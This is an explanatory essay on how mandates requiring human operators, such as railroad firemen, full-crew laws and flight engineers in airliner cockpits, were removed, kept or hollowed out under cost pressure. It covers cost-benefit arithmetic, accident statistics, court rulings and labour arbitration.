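# How safety and accountability mandates for human operators eroded under cost pressure

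## What operator mandates are, what they cost and why their safety value is hard to measure

An operator mandate is a binding requirement that a person fill a given role in some paid activity, on the ground that safety or accountability depends on it. Twentieth-century laws and labor agreements contained many such mandates, including a third crew member in the airliner cockpit, a second person on the train, a radio officer on the ship, a physician supervising the anesthetic, and a notary in the same room as the person signing. Someone has to pay these people, and as machines took over parts of the work, employers, manufacturers and sometimes governments asked whether they were still needed. Some mandates disappeared, some survived, and some survived only on paper. The question has returned with artificial intelligence because recent AI laws contain human oversight requirements, under which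 a person must be able to monitor an AI system, override it or decide in its place.

### Safety and accountability

The safety justification for requiring an operator rests on several separate jobs that happen to fall to one person. On most American freight trains, the locomotive engineer performs nearly all the actions that control the train's movement, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling on crew size by the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. The conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with whatever goes wrong. A conductor may also catch an error the engineer has missed, and can apply the emergency brake if the engineer collapses. In an emergency, the conductor sets hand brakes, separates cars to open a blocked crossing for an ambulance, and tells firefighters what the tank cars hold. One former engineer testified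 that the horn and bell had failed to warn a small child on the track. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive, where the child could see him, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

Automation can replace the conductor in some of these jobs but not others, and each device covers different ones. An alerter monitors the engineer's use of the controls, sounds alarms if nothing changes for a set time, and finally stops the train. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the first US federal rule on crew size, requires an alerter on certain trains with a crew of one. An alerter can stop the train if the engineer collapses, but it can't apply the hand brakes. Positive train control stops trains before certain collisions and overspeed derailments, but the agency counted eight of the conductor's safety functions that this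 system does not perform.

Lawmakers have also wanted mandates to provide accountability. If people later dispute a signature, a prescription or a medical decision, a named person has to answer for it and can lose a license over it. A machine might check identity documents more accurately than any notary, but it would not serve this purpose because no one can discipline it. Accident statistics have almost no bearing on this justification. Many mandates serve both safety and accountability. A supervising physician, for example, may catch a mistake and is also responsible if nobody catches it. If technology weakens the safety case for such a mandate, its defenders can still argue that it provides accountability.

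### The forms a mandate takes

The legal form matters because it decides whose consent a company needs before it can do without the person.

| Form | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A state law setting a minimum train crew | The legislature, or voters where the law allows referendums |
| Agency rule | A national minimum crew rule | The agency, if its reasons survive court review; the legislature above it |
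| Equipment certification | Approval of an aircraft type for a stated minimum crew | The manufacturer, by designing a new type, together with the certifying regulator |
| License condition | A nurse's license that requires a supervising physician | The legislature or the licensing authority |
| Collective agreement | A union contract fixing the crew complement, meaning the number and kind of crew | Employer and union, by bargaining or arbitration |

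Some of these routes are much more visible than others. Repealing a statute takes a public vote. A new machine that needs fewer people can make an old requirement irrelevant without a repeal. An employer can buy its way out of a union contract with higher pay or severance, but it cannot do that with a statute. A regulator can also grant one named company an exemption or waiver from a rule that still applies to everyone else.

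Higher authorities can also override lower ones. In 1970 Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation power to issue railroad safety rules "as necessary", and the Secretary delegated that power to the Federal Railroad Administration. The agency can therefore set crew sizes nationwide without a vote in Congress. One stated aim of its 2024 rule was to prevent a patchwork of state crew laws.

### What the extra person costs

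Let *c* be the cost of the extra person per trip, *L* the loss from one accident, *p*₁ the probability of an accident on a trip without that person, and *p*₂ the probability with them. The person pays for themselves when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *c*

or, put the other way round, when the fall in accident probability is larger than *c* / *L*.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a second crew member costs $400 a trip and might prevent an accident that kills ten people and destroys $58 million of property. One can value the deaths using the value of a statistical life, the sum that government analysts count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Ten deaths come to $142 million and the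 whole loss to $200 million. Dividing $400 by $200 million gives two in a million, so the crew member has to prevent at least two such accidents in every million trips to justify the cost.

Whether that is plausible depends on how dangerous the trips would be without the second person. If there would be five such accidents per million trips, the second person must prevent 40 percent of them to justify the wage. If there would be only one, even preventing every accident would not justify it. But if the accident would kill fifty people and cost $1 billion in all, the threshold drops to 0.4 accidents prevented per million trips. The second person would then justify the wage by preventing 40 percent of a one-in-a-million risk. This is a reason to treat dangerous cargo separately, as the 2024 train crew rule does.

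The formula counts everyone's losses, but the employer pays all of *c* and may bear only part of *L*. If a company expects to bear a tenth of the loss, with passengers, neighbors and the public bearing the rest, it will find the extra person unprofitable unless they prevent ten times as many accidents as the formula requires. Cost pressure can therefore eliminate posts that are worth their cost to society as a whole. The reverse also happens, because workers and unions gain from a post that others pay for.

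Even *c* is open to dispute, because it could include or exclude the wages a company would have saved by cutting the post later, had the rule allowed it. The Federal Railroad Administration left such savings out of its estimate for the 2024 rule. The Eleventh Circuit majority accepted this, partly because railroads could still apply to run one-person trains, but the dissenting judge thought the omission was enough to invalidate the rule.

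### Why accident records rarely settle it

The fall in accident probability is much harder to measure than the wage. Suppose a railroad runs *n* trips with one-person crews and has no accident. If the true probability of an accident is *p* per trip, the chance of having none in *n* trips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the accident rate is about 3/*n* per trip.

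In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of endoscopic operations. They credit the rule to Hanley and give it for *n* above 30. If a surgeon has done 300 operations with no deaths, the death rate is probably below one in a hundred, but the record is too short to show that it is below one in a thousand.

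For rare catastrophes the numbers become forbidding. Showing that the accident rate is below one in a million takes about three million trips without an accident. A railroad that runs 500 trips a day would need more than sixteen years, and a single accident along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. Over sixteen years the signals, the trains and the staff all change, so the early trips say little about the later ones. (The same arithmetic governs how many miles an automated car must drive before anyone can call it safer than a human driver.)

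That bound covers only one arrangement, and the policy question is about the difference between two. If one-person trains really had two accidents per million trips and two-person trains had one, a study with the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference) would need roughly 23 million trips of each kind. About seventy accidents would occur during those trips, so no regulator could ethically run the experiment.

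An automated system that would replace a human operator is no easier to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a computer system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. If one copy is tested, the expected time to the first failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

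Individual error rates are not enough to calculate how often a two-person crew will miss a signal. If each person misses one signal in a thousand, together they miss one in a million only if their lapses are independent. The lapses of two people on the same night shift, one of them used to deferring to the other, are not independent. Designers of backup software similarly assume that separately written versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the failure rates that matter.

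General accident trends by themselves show very little about the safety of trains with only one person on board. In support of its 2024 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration reported that accidents caused by human factors rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022, but most American trains had at least two people on board. The rise may be a reason for caution about railroads in general.

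### Who has to prove it

When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. The Federal Railroad Administration declined to require two-person crews in 2019, then required them in 2024. It had no statistics tying crew size to accidents either time, but it had changed its view of how to act without such data.

The judges who reviewed the 2024 rule split in the same way. The Eleventh Circuit majority held that demanding statistical certainty would force the agency to wait for a substantial number of accidents, and it quoted an earlier case: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." Judge Branch, dissenting, objected that the agency had not identified a single accident attributable to a one-person crew. Both observations are correct, but the judges reached opposite results because the majority put the burden of proof on the railroads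 and Branch put it on the agency.

Regulators often assign the burden of proof by requiring an equivalent level of safety, meaning that an alternative must be at least as safe as the arrangement it replaces. Under the 2024 rule, a large railroad that wants one-person trains must show that they would be "as safe or safer" than trains with two. The railroads told the court that this was virtually impossible in practice, and the majority replied that they had not supported the claim. Given the 3/*n* bound, the railroads would be right if the agency insisted on accident counts. The agency instead asks for a risk assessment, in which the railroad lists the hazards, estimates each one and explains how it will reduce them. The decision then depends on how the regulator judges that analysis, and the regulator can be strict or lenient without changing the rule.

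Small railroads that had already run one-person trains for two years got easier terms. They could continue after notifying the agency and adopting certain safeguards, because the agency considered two years a reasonably long record. A railroad with two trains a day completes about 1,460 trips in that time. An accident-free record of that length is compatible with an accident probability as high as one in 490 per trip, so the safety case had to rest mostly on the safeguards, which included the alerter.

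Either side could reasonably bear the burden of proof. Wages are a limited and reversible expense, unlike the destruction of a town by fire, which is a reason to make the side that wants fewer operators prove its case. But if proof means accident statistics, hardly any mandate could ever end, however obsolete, and the money spent on it couldn't go to track repairs or better brakes that might save more lives.

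### Removed, kept or hollowed

Erosion means removing, narrowing or not enforcing a mandate, and it can happen while a human remains in the role. A mandate can disappear, stay in place with the person still doing the job, or be hollowed, meaning that the person stays in the role but lacks the time, information or authority to do what lawmakers created it for. Supervision is especially easy to hollow. If one physician supervises a single procedure at a cost of *c*, raising the supervision ratio (the largest number of procedures, workers or machines one responsible person may oversee at once) to four lowers the cost per procedure to *c*/4. Every procedure still has a supervisor on record, but the supervisor may not be able to reach the fourth patient in time, and a count of mandates still in force will miss this. The person who signs also continues to take the blame for work they could not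 have checked.

Opponents of a mandate often call it featherbedding, meaning that it keeps workers in paid jobs that are no longer needed. This is sometimes true. American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology changed, and the 2024 rule did not restore the larger crews. The railroads that challenged the rule nevertheless suggested that its real purpose was to please a political constituency, which the Eleventh Circuit majority dismissed as speculation.

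Defenders reply that the role exists for rare emergencies, so idle hours don't prove it unnecessary. Someone whose job is to act when the engineer collapses will have nothing of that kind to do on almost every trip. But the same argument could defend any post indefinitely. It can be tested only when its proponents name the emergency, estimate how often it occurs and explain what the person would do that a device or a colleague elsewhere could not. The conductor who saved the child clearly did something that neither could have done, but his case doesn't show how often such rescues happen in a million trips.

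Comparing mandates across industries can help with these questions, but the well-documented cases are not a random sample. A mandate leaves many records when it becomes the subject of a strike, a court case or an accident inquiry, but hardly any when a company quietly stops filling the post. The mandates for railroad firemen, flight engineers, ship radio officers and supervising physicians are worth studying because they are well documented. We can use them to learn how a mandate fell or lasted and who had to prove what, but not to estimate what share of all mandates survived or how often removing one did harm.

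## Railroad firemen and full-crew laws, 1907 to 1972

### What the fireman did

The fireman on a steam locomotive kept up the fire that boiled the water. At first he chose and loaded wood, and later he mostly shoveled coal. He also watched the water level and steam pressure while the engineer drove. Machinery was taking over some of this work before diesels became common. Figures in *Missouri Pac. R. v. Norwood* (U.S. District Court, Western District of Arkansas, 1935) imply that by 1931 about a fifth of the Missouri Pacific's 1,249 locomotives had mechanical stokers and about a fifth burned oil.

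A diesel has no fire or boiler, so the fireman lost his main task. He still kept a lookout from the left side of the cab, relayed signals to the engineer, and dealt with mechanical faults while the train was moving. The firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, set out to keep him in the cab. It began signing agreements with individual railroads in 1933, and in 1937 nearly all of them joined the National Diesel Agreement, which put a fireman on practically every diesel, according to the history in the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967). The concession probably cost the railroads little at the time, since most trains still ran on steam, but by the 1950s almost all of them ran on diesel.

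### State full-crew laws

Some states also protected the fireman's job by statute. Arkansas passed a "full-crew" law in 1907 that required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on freight trains of 25 cars or more. It applied to railroads with lines longer than fifty miles, which could face a fine of $100 to $500 for each train that broke the rule. A 1913 law required a similar crew of six for switching cars in larger towns.

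The first court cases were about the third brakeman. Brakemen had coupled cars by stepping between them and had set the brakes by hand, but by 1907 trains had automatic couplers, and the engineer could apply air brakes to every car from the cab. Arkansas legislators had anticipated the argument that this equipment made a third brakeman unnecessary, and their law applied "regardless of any modern equipment of automatic couplers and air brakes". When the state sued the Rock Island railroad for running trains with two brakemen, the company answered that a third would have had no duties and that the law made it spend money for a useless purpose.

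In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railway Company v. State of Arkansas* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without deciding whether the third brakeman was useful. The justices relied on an earlier case about stoves in passenger cars, in which they had said that people might doubt whether such a safety rule worked, but the state should settle the question.

Twenty years later the Missouri Pacific argued that railroading had changed too much for the old rulings to hold. In *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company v. Norwood* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the railroad's complaint because it had not alleged enough facts. The Court put the burden on the railroad to prove that the dangers had disappeared or lessened, or that the expense had become relatively greater.

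The railroad went back to the trial court and tried to do so, with more than 1,900 pages of testimony and about 100 exhibits. Much of this evidence supported both sides. Stronger cars and better brakes made trains safer, but the railroad had bought them partly to run heavier and faster trains, and its engines had nearly doubled in weight and power since 1907. Trainmen testified that the "automatic" couplers often closed from the shock of another coupling, so someone had to pull or kick them open. The Arkansas laws remained in force.

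### The firemen dispute

Outside the states with full-crew laws, the fireman's job depended on the union contract. In 1956 the railroads, under pressure from other forms of transport, proposed that management alone should decide where to use firemen. They dropped the proposal in return for a three-year truce. In November 1959 they served formal notice that they wanted to eliminate firemen from freight and yard service and end the rules on crew size. The unions replied in 1960 with proposals to extend the use of firemen and to guarantee at least a conductor and two brakemen on each train.

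President Eisenhower appointed a commission of fifteen, with five members each from the railroads, the unions and the public. It held 96 days of hearings and reported in February 1962. The railroads reluctantly accepted its recommendations, but the unions rejected them. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the two sides had exhausted the procedures of the Railway Labor Act, the federal law on railroad bargaining. The unions could now strike, and the railroads could impose their own rules.

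President Kennedy then appointed a panel of three to investigate. Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963) warned that a strike would stop traffic on 92 percent of the country's railroad mileage. It also showed that the two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggested. The railroads accepted that most of the fireman's work on freight diesels was necessary, but argued that other crew members could do it and that two people in the cab could do the work of three. They had always accepted a fireman on passenger diesels, where he and the engineer were the only people in the cab. The unions hinted that some daytime yard jobs and branch-line jobs could be eliminated.

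The board proposed to settle the rest case by case. When a fireman's job fell vacant, the railroad could leave it empty and notify the union, which had five days to protest. The union then had to show that losing the job would unduly endanger safety or overburden the remaining crew. If the parties could not agree within fifteen days, a special procedure would decide the matter in another fifteen, and the job would stay empty throughout. This reversed the position in the Arkansas cases by putting the burden of proof on the side that wanted to keep the fireman. The board's one fixed requirement was that no yard diesel should run with one man in the cab unless it had a "dead man's control", which stops the engine if the driver lets go, or a similar device.

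The unions rejected this too. On July 22, 1963, with a strike days away, Kennedy asked Congress to let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, set interim rules for up to two years. Congress chose a temporary arbitration board instead. Public Law 88-108, passed by August 28, barred strikes over firemen and crew size, barred one-sided changes to either, and sent both issues to the board, which had two railroad members, two union members and three neutrals. Time called it the first arbitration Congress had imposed in peacetime.

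Late that year, Arbitration Board 282 announced an award that allowed the railroads to eliminate 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, which employed 33,000 firemen by *Time*'s count. Both union members of the board dissented, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963).

### The safety arguments

The unions argued that the fireman was a second lookout, could take over if the engineer collapsed, and could inspect and repair equipment on the move. They said other crew members had their own work and could not do his as well. They conceded that technology had removed some hazards but pointed to longer and faster trains, heavier road traffic at crossings, and pressure to switch cars more quickly. The railroads replied that on a freight train someone else was available for each of these jobs.

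The arbitrators found no evidence for the popular version of the railroads' case, that firemen were "being paid to do nothing". They considered the fireman unnecessary as a lookout in the great majority of cases, and also unnecessary for certain mechanical duties. However, he was clearly needed to take over from an incapacitated engineer on yard engines without a working dead-man control. They also concluded that some other assignments needed a fireman to prevent excessive danger or an undue burden on the crew.

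This method was better than arguing about whether firemen in general were useful, and it explains how the board could eliminate most of the jobs while finding that the firemen did work. It did not settle the hardest question, which was how much more safety to require once a minimum standard had been met. The arbitrators acknowledged that safety was relative and that the answer depended on circumstances, but they had no measurement of how many accidents the second lookout prevented.

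### Job guarantees and attrition

The award treated firemen's posts separately from the firemen who held them. A fireman with more than ten years of active service could keep his job until he retired or resigned. One with two to ten years was entitled to a comparable job. Those with less than two years received severance of up to six months' pay.

By 1967, according to the D.C. Circuit, the railroads had cut 18,000 firemen, paid about $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for 1,200 men. The benefits averaged about $2,000 for each man cut. If a post stayed empty, a railroad recovered a payment of six months' wages in roughly six months, so dismissing the newest firemen cost far less than employing them for decades.

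The railroads could eliminate senior men's jobs only by attrition, leaving a job empty when its holder retired, resigned or won promotion. At an illustrative rate of 6 percent a year, about half of a protected group would remain after eleven years. The railroads had offered similar terms before the award, with financial aid for men with less than ten years' seniority and attrition for the rest. Emergency Board No. 154 defended such terms as fair because the workers had no control over the changes, while the railroads and society had benefited from them.

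The unions never consented to the award, though guarantees of this kind are often described as something a union receives in exchange for its consent. The terms kept thousands of long-serving men from losing their jobs at once, but they did nothing for safety, because a train that needs a fireman still needs one after the present fireman retires. Attrition is therefore a reasonable response to the claim that workers deserve protection, but it doesn't address the claim that the train is unsafe without them. The arbitrators dealt with the safety claim by allowing some jobs to continue.

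Railroads promoted firemen to engineer, so the job also served as training. The emergency board noted that if too few firemen remained to supply qualified engineers, the parties would have to negotiate a training program.

When the award expired in early 1966, the unions argued that the old diesel agreements came back into force because Congress had limited the award to two years. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It held that under the Railway Labor Act, existing working rules stay in force until someone changes them through the proper procedure, so the reduced crews had become a "new plateau". The judges added that restoring the old rules would also wipe out the lifetime guarantees. The temporary award had permanently changed the starting point for bargaining, and the unions now had to regain jobs rather than keep them. The dispute continued, and a later presidential panel, Emergency Board No.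 177, declined to recount "contentions so well-known and a history so long".

### State laws after the award

The award did not change the state full-crew laws. A railroad spokesman had told the Senate in 1963 that these laws, in force in thirteen states, protected 25.9 percent of firemen's positions in freight and yard service. By Time's count of 33,000 firemen, that would be about 8,500 jobs. The railroads went to court in Arkansas to argue that Public Law 88-108 had overridden the laws, and they won at trial. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co.* (1966). The majority reasoned that Congress had wanted to stop a strike over union contracts, and that crew sizes in full-crew states had never depended on those contracts.

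To remove firemen in states with full-crew laws, the railroads had to persuade legislators or voters. Arkansas voters decisively defeated a 1958 ballot proposal to repeal that state's laws. New York's Public Service Commission recommended complete repeal in 1960. In 1966 the legislature repealed two of the state's three laws but explicitly refused to repeal the third, which required a fireman as well as an engineer in the cab.

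The railroads also tried the constitutional argument again. This time the trial court in Arkansas heard the evidence and found that full crews had no substantial effect on safety and that any small benefit was not worth the cost. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should not make that comparison in place of the legislature. Where the evidence was conflicting and inconclusive, the Court said, elected representatives should decide how much society would pay for railroad safety. The opinion quoted Arbitration Board 282 at length, although the board had largely sided with the railroads, because its findings showed how much the answer depended on judgment.

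The railroads' cost figures were also weak. They estimated that the Arkansas laws cost them $7.6 million a year, but this was the total wages of the workers they considered unnecessary. They admitted that the true cost was lower, because without firemen they would owe engineers a special allowance and expected more overtime and somewhat slower operations, but they did not estimate these expenses. The laws also affected companies unequally. All seventeen railroads that ran only within Arkansas were exempt because their lines were short, while ten of the eleven interstate railroads had to comply with the 1907 law. The justices accepted that this could be reasonable, since trains on short lines were often slower and small companies less able to pay. The exemption also let legislators require large crews without directly imposing the wages on any purely local railroad.

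Railroad accidents increased between 1964 and 1966, while crews were shrinking. The trial judges noted that the rise had begun before the award took effect, and called any link to crew size pure speculation. The general trend could not settle whether smaller crews caused more accidents, and the judges described the statistics as not entirely satisfactory either way.

### From five crew members to two

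In 1963 a freight train typically carried an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and two brakemen. The award removed most of the firemen, but the arbitrators refused to set a single national number for the rest of the crew. A railroad or union that wanted to change the number of brakemen had to negotiate locally, and a special local board could decide if the talks failed. Many local agreements and awards followed. Emergency Board No. 154 had recommended that any reductions in these crews come only through attrition, with severance and retraining offers to speed it up.

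By the 1990s the usual crew was an engineer and a conductor. Railroads had cut the brakemen's jobs as well as the firemen's. They had argued in 1963 that two people in the cab could do the work of three. Cutting another job to save wages would leave one person on board, which the federal rule of 2024 restricts.

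## Flight engineers and the two-pilot cockpit, 1948 to 1989

### The 80,000-pound rule

New engines took away much of a third crew member's work in the cockpit, as they had in the locomotive cab. The flight engineer began as a flying mechanic. Pan American put mechanics on some of its aircraft in 1933 because it flew to Latin American airfields with few repair facilities, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's staff magazine, FAA World (1981). On the four-engine airliners of the 1940s, the engineer stayed at his instruments, controlled engine power, tracked fuel and watched for signs of trouble. The twin-engine DC-3 had 188 items that required the crew's attention, the DC-6 had 445, and the Lockheed Constellation had 629. Lockheed gave 395 of the Constellation's items to an engineer with his own panel and a seat facing sideways.

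After a series of fatal crashes in 1947, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Pilots had pressed for the rule, and the airlines had opposed it as unnecessary on domestic routes. Weight was easy to check but was a poor measure of the crew's workload. The rule did not cover the 73,000-pound DC-4, which had been in most of the accidents. According to FAA World, none of the crashes had been caused by the lack of a flight engineer.

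The DC-6 was above the limit but had no engineer's station. American Airlines asked for an exemption, arguing that the engineer would have to ride in the center jump seat (a spare seat for observers), where he could not reach the controls. The Board refused, saying he could still perform important duties and give the crew an extra pair of eyes. This differed from the original justification, which was to relieve the pilots of mechanical work.

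The Board also let the airlines decide whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Eight followed Pan American and used mechanics, four used pilots, and United used both. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), would not admit engineers, so most of them formed their own union, the Flight Engineers' International Association. Relations became so bad that at one airline someone chalked lines on the cockpit floor to mark each side's territory.

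### The Eastern Air Lines board of 1958

Jets made the quarrel urgent because pilots feared for their jobs. One jet could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s without needing more pilots in the cockpit. In 1956 ALPA resolved that its members would fly turbine aircraft only if a qualified pilot occupied every crew station, including the engineer's.

At Eastern Air Lines, which employed about 600 flight engineers and had ordered 20 DC-8 jets and 40 Electra turboprops, the pilots' and engineers' unions both threatened not to fly. President Eisenhower appointed a board of three under the Railway Labor Act, which also covers airlines. The board's *Report to the President* (Emergency Board No. 120, 1958) described two incompatible demands. The engineers wanted everyone in the third seat to hold a mechanic's license, and Eastern to keep the job even if the government repealed its rule. The pilots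 wanted the third crew member to be qualified as both a pilot and an engineer, and Eastern stayed neutral.

The board found little difference in safety between the two kinds of engineer on piston aircraft. Eastern's engineers did not do repairs or certify aircraft as airworthy, so their duties did not require a mechanic's license. On a jet they would have even less mechanical work. Jets had no propellers, cowl flaps or cylinder heads to manage, and their heating, de-icing and pressurization systems were simpler. Fuel and fire controls moved to the pilots' panel. If one of the four generators failed, a warning came on and the other three carried the load. The Air Force already flew large jets without a flight engineer.

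Meanwhile the pilots would have more to do, because jets flew faster and higher, burned fuel quickly at low altitude and left little time to correct a mistake. The board concluded that the third crew member should be able to navigate, handle the radio, relieve the copilot and land the aircraft in an emergency. It also regarded the feud as a hazard, since a divided crew might not cooperate at a critical moment.

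Emergency Board No. 120 proposed protecting the engineers by letting them keep their seniority on piston and turboprop aircraft and having Eastern pay to train those who wanted to qualify as pilots. The board admitted that its reasoning arguably applied to turboprops too, and that it had left them out partly to calm the engineers' fears. Concern for the people already in the job shaped a safety recommendation, as it did with the railroad firemen.

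Both unions wanted a third person in the cockpit, the law required one, and nobody asked the board whether a crew of two could fly a jet. The board thought it should err on the side of caution if it erred at all. It also observed that competition mattered less in a regulated industry that the government might have to subsidize.

Several airlines tried to satisfy both unions by carrying both a mechanic and a third pilot, making a cockpit crew of four. The extra pilot had no meaningful duties and was nicknamed the "featherbird". Removing him took nearly six years and a presidential commission, and by the end ALPA controlled the third seat on all but four US airlines.

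### A workload test for each aircraft type

In April 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), which later reviewed this test, explains how it worked. A manufacturer proposes a minimum crew for a new type of aircraft and has to show that this crew is enough to operate it safely. The FAA considers the workload on each crew member, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kinds of flying the aircraft will do.

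An appendix to the regulation lists six basic functions that make up the workload:

- controlling the flight path
- avoiding collisions
- navigating
- communicating
- operating and monitoring the engines and other systems
- making command decisions

The certifier then looks at what makes these functions harder or easier, including the number, urgency and complexity of the procedures, how visible the instruments and warnings are, how long the crew must concentrate, and how much monitoring the systems need en route. Other factors are whether automation can isolate a fault without the crew's help, whether one emergency may lead to another, and what happens if a pilot collapses.

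The regulation does not turn these factors into a score. In practice, manufacturers used time-line analysis. Engineers listed the tasks in each part of a flight, estimated how long they took, and compared the result with the time available and with the result for an earlier aircraft. This method measured physical actions fairly well but left out mental effort. Test pilots then flew the aircraft and rated the workload.

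The DC-9-80, a stretched version of the DC-9, went through more than 1,000 hours of flight tests, and the FAA took part in about 40 percent of them. In what the testers called a "mini-airline", crews flew three days in a row through busy airspace, by day and night, with simulated equipment failures and a simulated pilot collapse. The evaluators unanimously concluded that two pilots were enough. ALPA read the same daily logs and pointed to many pilot errors, which it found worrying because the workload had never been high.

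The manufacturer had to prove only that two pilots were sufficient, which is easier than proving that they were as safe as three. The FAA considered itself bound to approve any design that met this standard, and it claimed no power to make the manufacturer test a larger crew for comparison. ALPA disputed this reading of the law. Because new designs were compared with earlier aircraft, each approval also helped justify the next. Boeing, for example, planned to show that the workload on the 757 and 767 was no higher than on the two-pilot 737.

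### Three pilots on the 737

The FAA approved the first DC-9 for two pilots in 1965 without much controversy. ALPA then adopted a policy that new jet types should have three. The Boeing 737, which the FAA certified for two in 1967, became the main subject of dispute.

A type certificate sets only the minimum crew, so a union could still win a larger one by contract. In 1970 federal arbitrators ordered a crew of three on United's 737s for the length of the next contract. They thought two should ultimately be possible, but that a third pilot would add to safety while the aircraft was new. Western, Wien and Frontier followed United. In 1971 another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two pilots because it flew in light traffic and good weather.

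The 737 had no station for a third pilot, who sat in the jump seat. An FAA inspector could claim that seat without notice, so airlines couldn't give the third pilot any duty the crew depended on. The contract guaranteed his job, but the cockpit's design left him almost nothing to do. ALPA could still argue that he was useful as a lookout and a reserve.

Airlines gradually bargained away the third crew position. Piedmont offered its pilots higher pay and shorter hours for accepting a crew of two, and Frontier made a similar deal. Wien's pilots gave in after a 21-month strike. By 1979, United and Western were the only US airlines still flying the 737 with a crew of three.

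### The Task Force of 1981

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots. ALPA threatened a one-day national stoppage for March 2, 1981, and the new Reagan administration averted it by promising an independent review. Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis said ALPA's president pledged in return that the union would accept the findings. The FAA had no administrator at the time, which was another reason to go outside the agency.

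John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, chaired the Task Force, with Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. They had 120 days. They held ten days of public hearings, watched crews from the cockpit on dozens of flights, visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe, and had their own experts reanalyze the accident data.

Their unanimous report of July 2, 1981 found that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots, that the FAA had certified it properly, and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 were still in development, so the members said only that two pilots could "potentially" fly them safely as designed, subject to certification. They thought an aircraft's size alone did not require a larger crew, but that flights longer than about eight hours should carry relief crews.

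They attached recommendations rather than binding conditions. They said the FAA should hire people who understood digital flight controls and software, bring working airline pilots into its certification teams, and improve the ratings that test pilots gave. They also said it should test combinations of broken equipment when deciding on crew size. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items out of order, and pilots had complained that these could include the automation that was supposed to replace the third crew member. The Task Force also found that the minimum-crew chapter of the FAA's flight test guide did not yet exist, sixteen years after the workload test was introduced.

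### Were three safer than two?

ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, without claiming that two were unsafe. A third could look for other aircraft, catch mistakes, deal with the cabin and take over tasks when the unexpected happened. ALPA's president compared the third pilot to a backup system and said the laws of probability favored redundancy, although this holds fully only if crew members' errors are independent. The manufacturers and airlines answered that a third person with little to do became bored and distracted the others. ALPA has since had to defend the second seat against proposals for a single pilot. Freeze, in *Aviation's Safeguard*, gives its position that two experienced, rested pilots are an airliner's most vital safety feature.

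Both sides had produced accident statistics, and McLucas and colleagues rejected the stronger claims of each. Boeing said two-crew jets had a significantly better record. But crew size had made no evident difference in most accidents that involved crew error, often because only the pilot at the controls had time to act. ALPA had made three-crew aircraft look better by counting turboprops, which had more crew-related accidents, in the two-crew group.

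The Task Force then compiled its own figures for US passenger jets. The first four rows cover 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had linked 74 of these to the crew. The last row covers mid-air collisions from 1967 to 1979 that the crew might have been able to avoid.

| Measure | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
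| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Avoidable mid-air collisions per million departures | 0.220 | 0.207 |

The large gap in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on the 747, which had nothing to do with crew size. For crew-related accidents, two-crew jets had a slightly lower rate per departure but a much higher rate per hour, because they flew shorter trips. The Task Force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports, and this choice seems right. It concluded that the two records were statistically indistinguishable and "therefore" that two-crew aircraft were at least as safe.

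That last inference is too strong. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two crew members and 51 with three. With counts this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.0 fewer to 0.5 more accidents per million departures for two-person crews than for three-person crews. The interval also doesn't account for differences in the aircraft's age, size and routes.

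A benefit within that range could have justified the third pilot's wage. By one estimate at the time, a third pilot cost $200,000 a year per aircraft, including training, because an airline needs about four crews per jet. At an illustrative 2,000 flights a year, that is $100 a flight. Today's federal value of a statistical life is roughly $4 million in 1981 prices, so a crash that kills 100 people would cost $400 million. Having a third pilot would cover this cost by preventing one such crash in four million flights, an effect too small for ten years of accident data to confirm or rule out.

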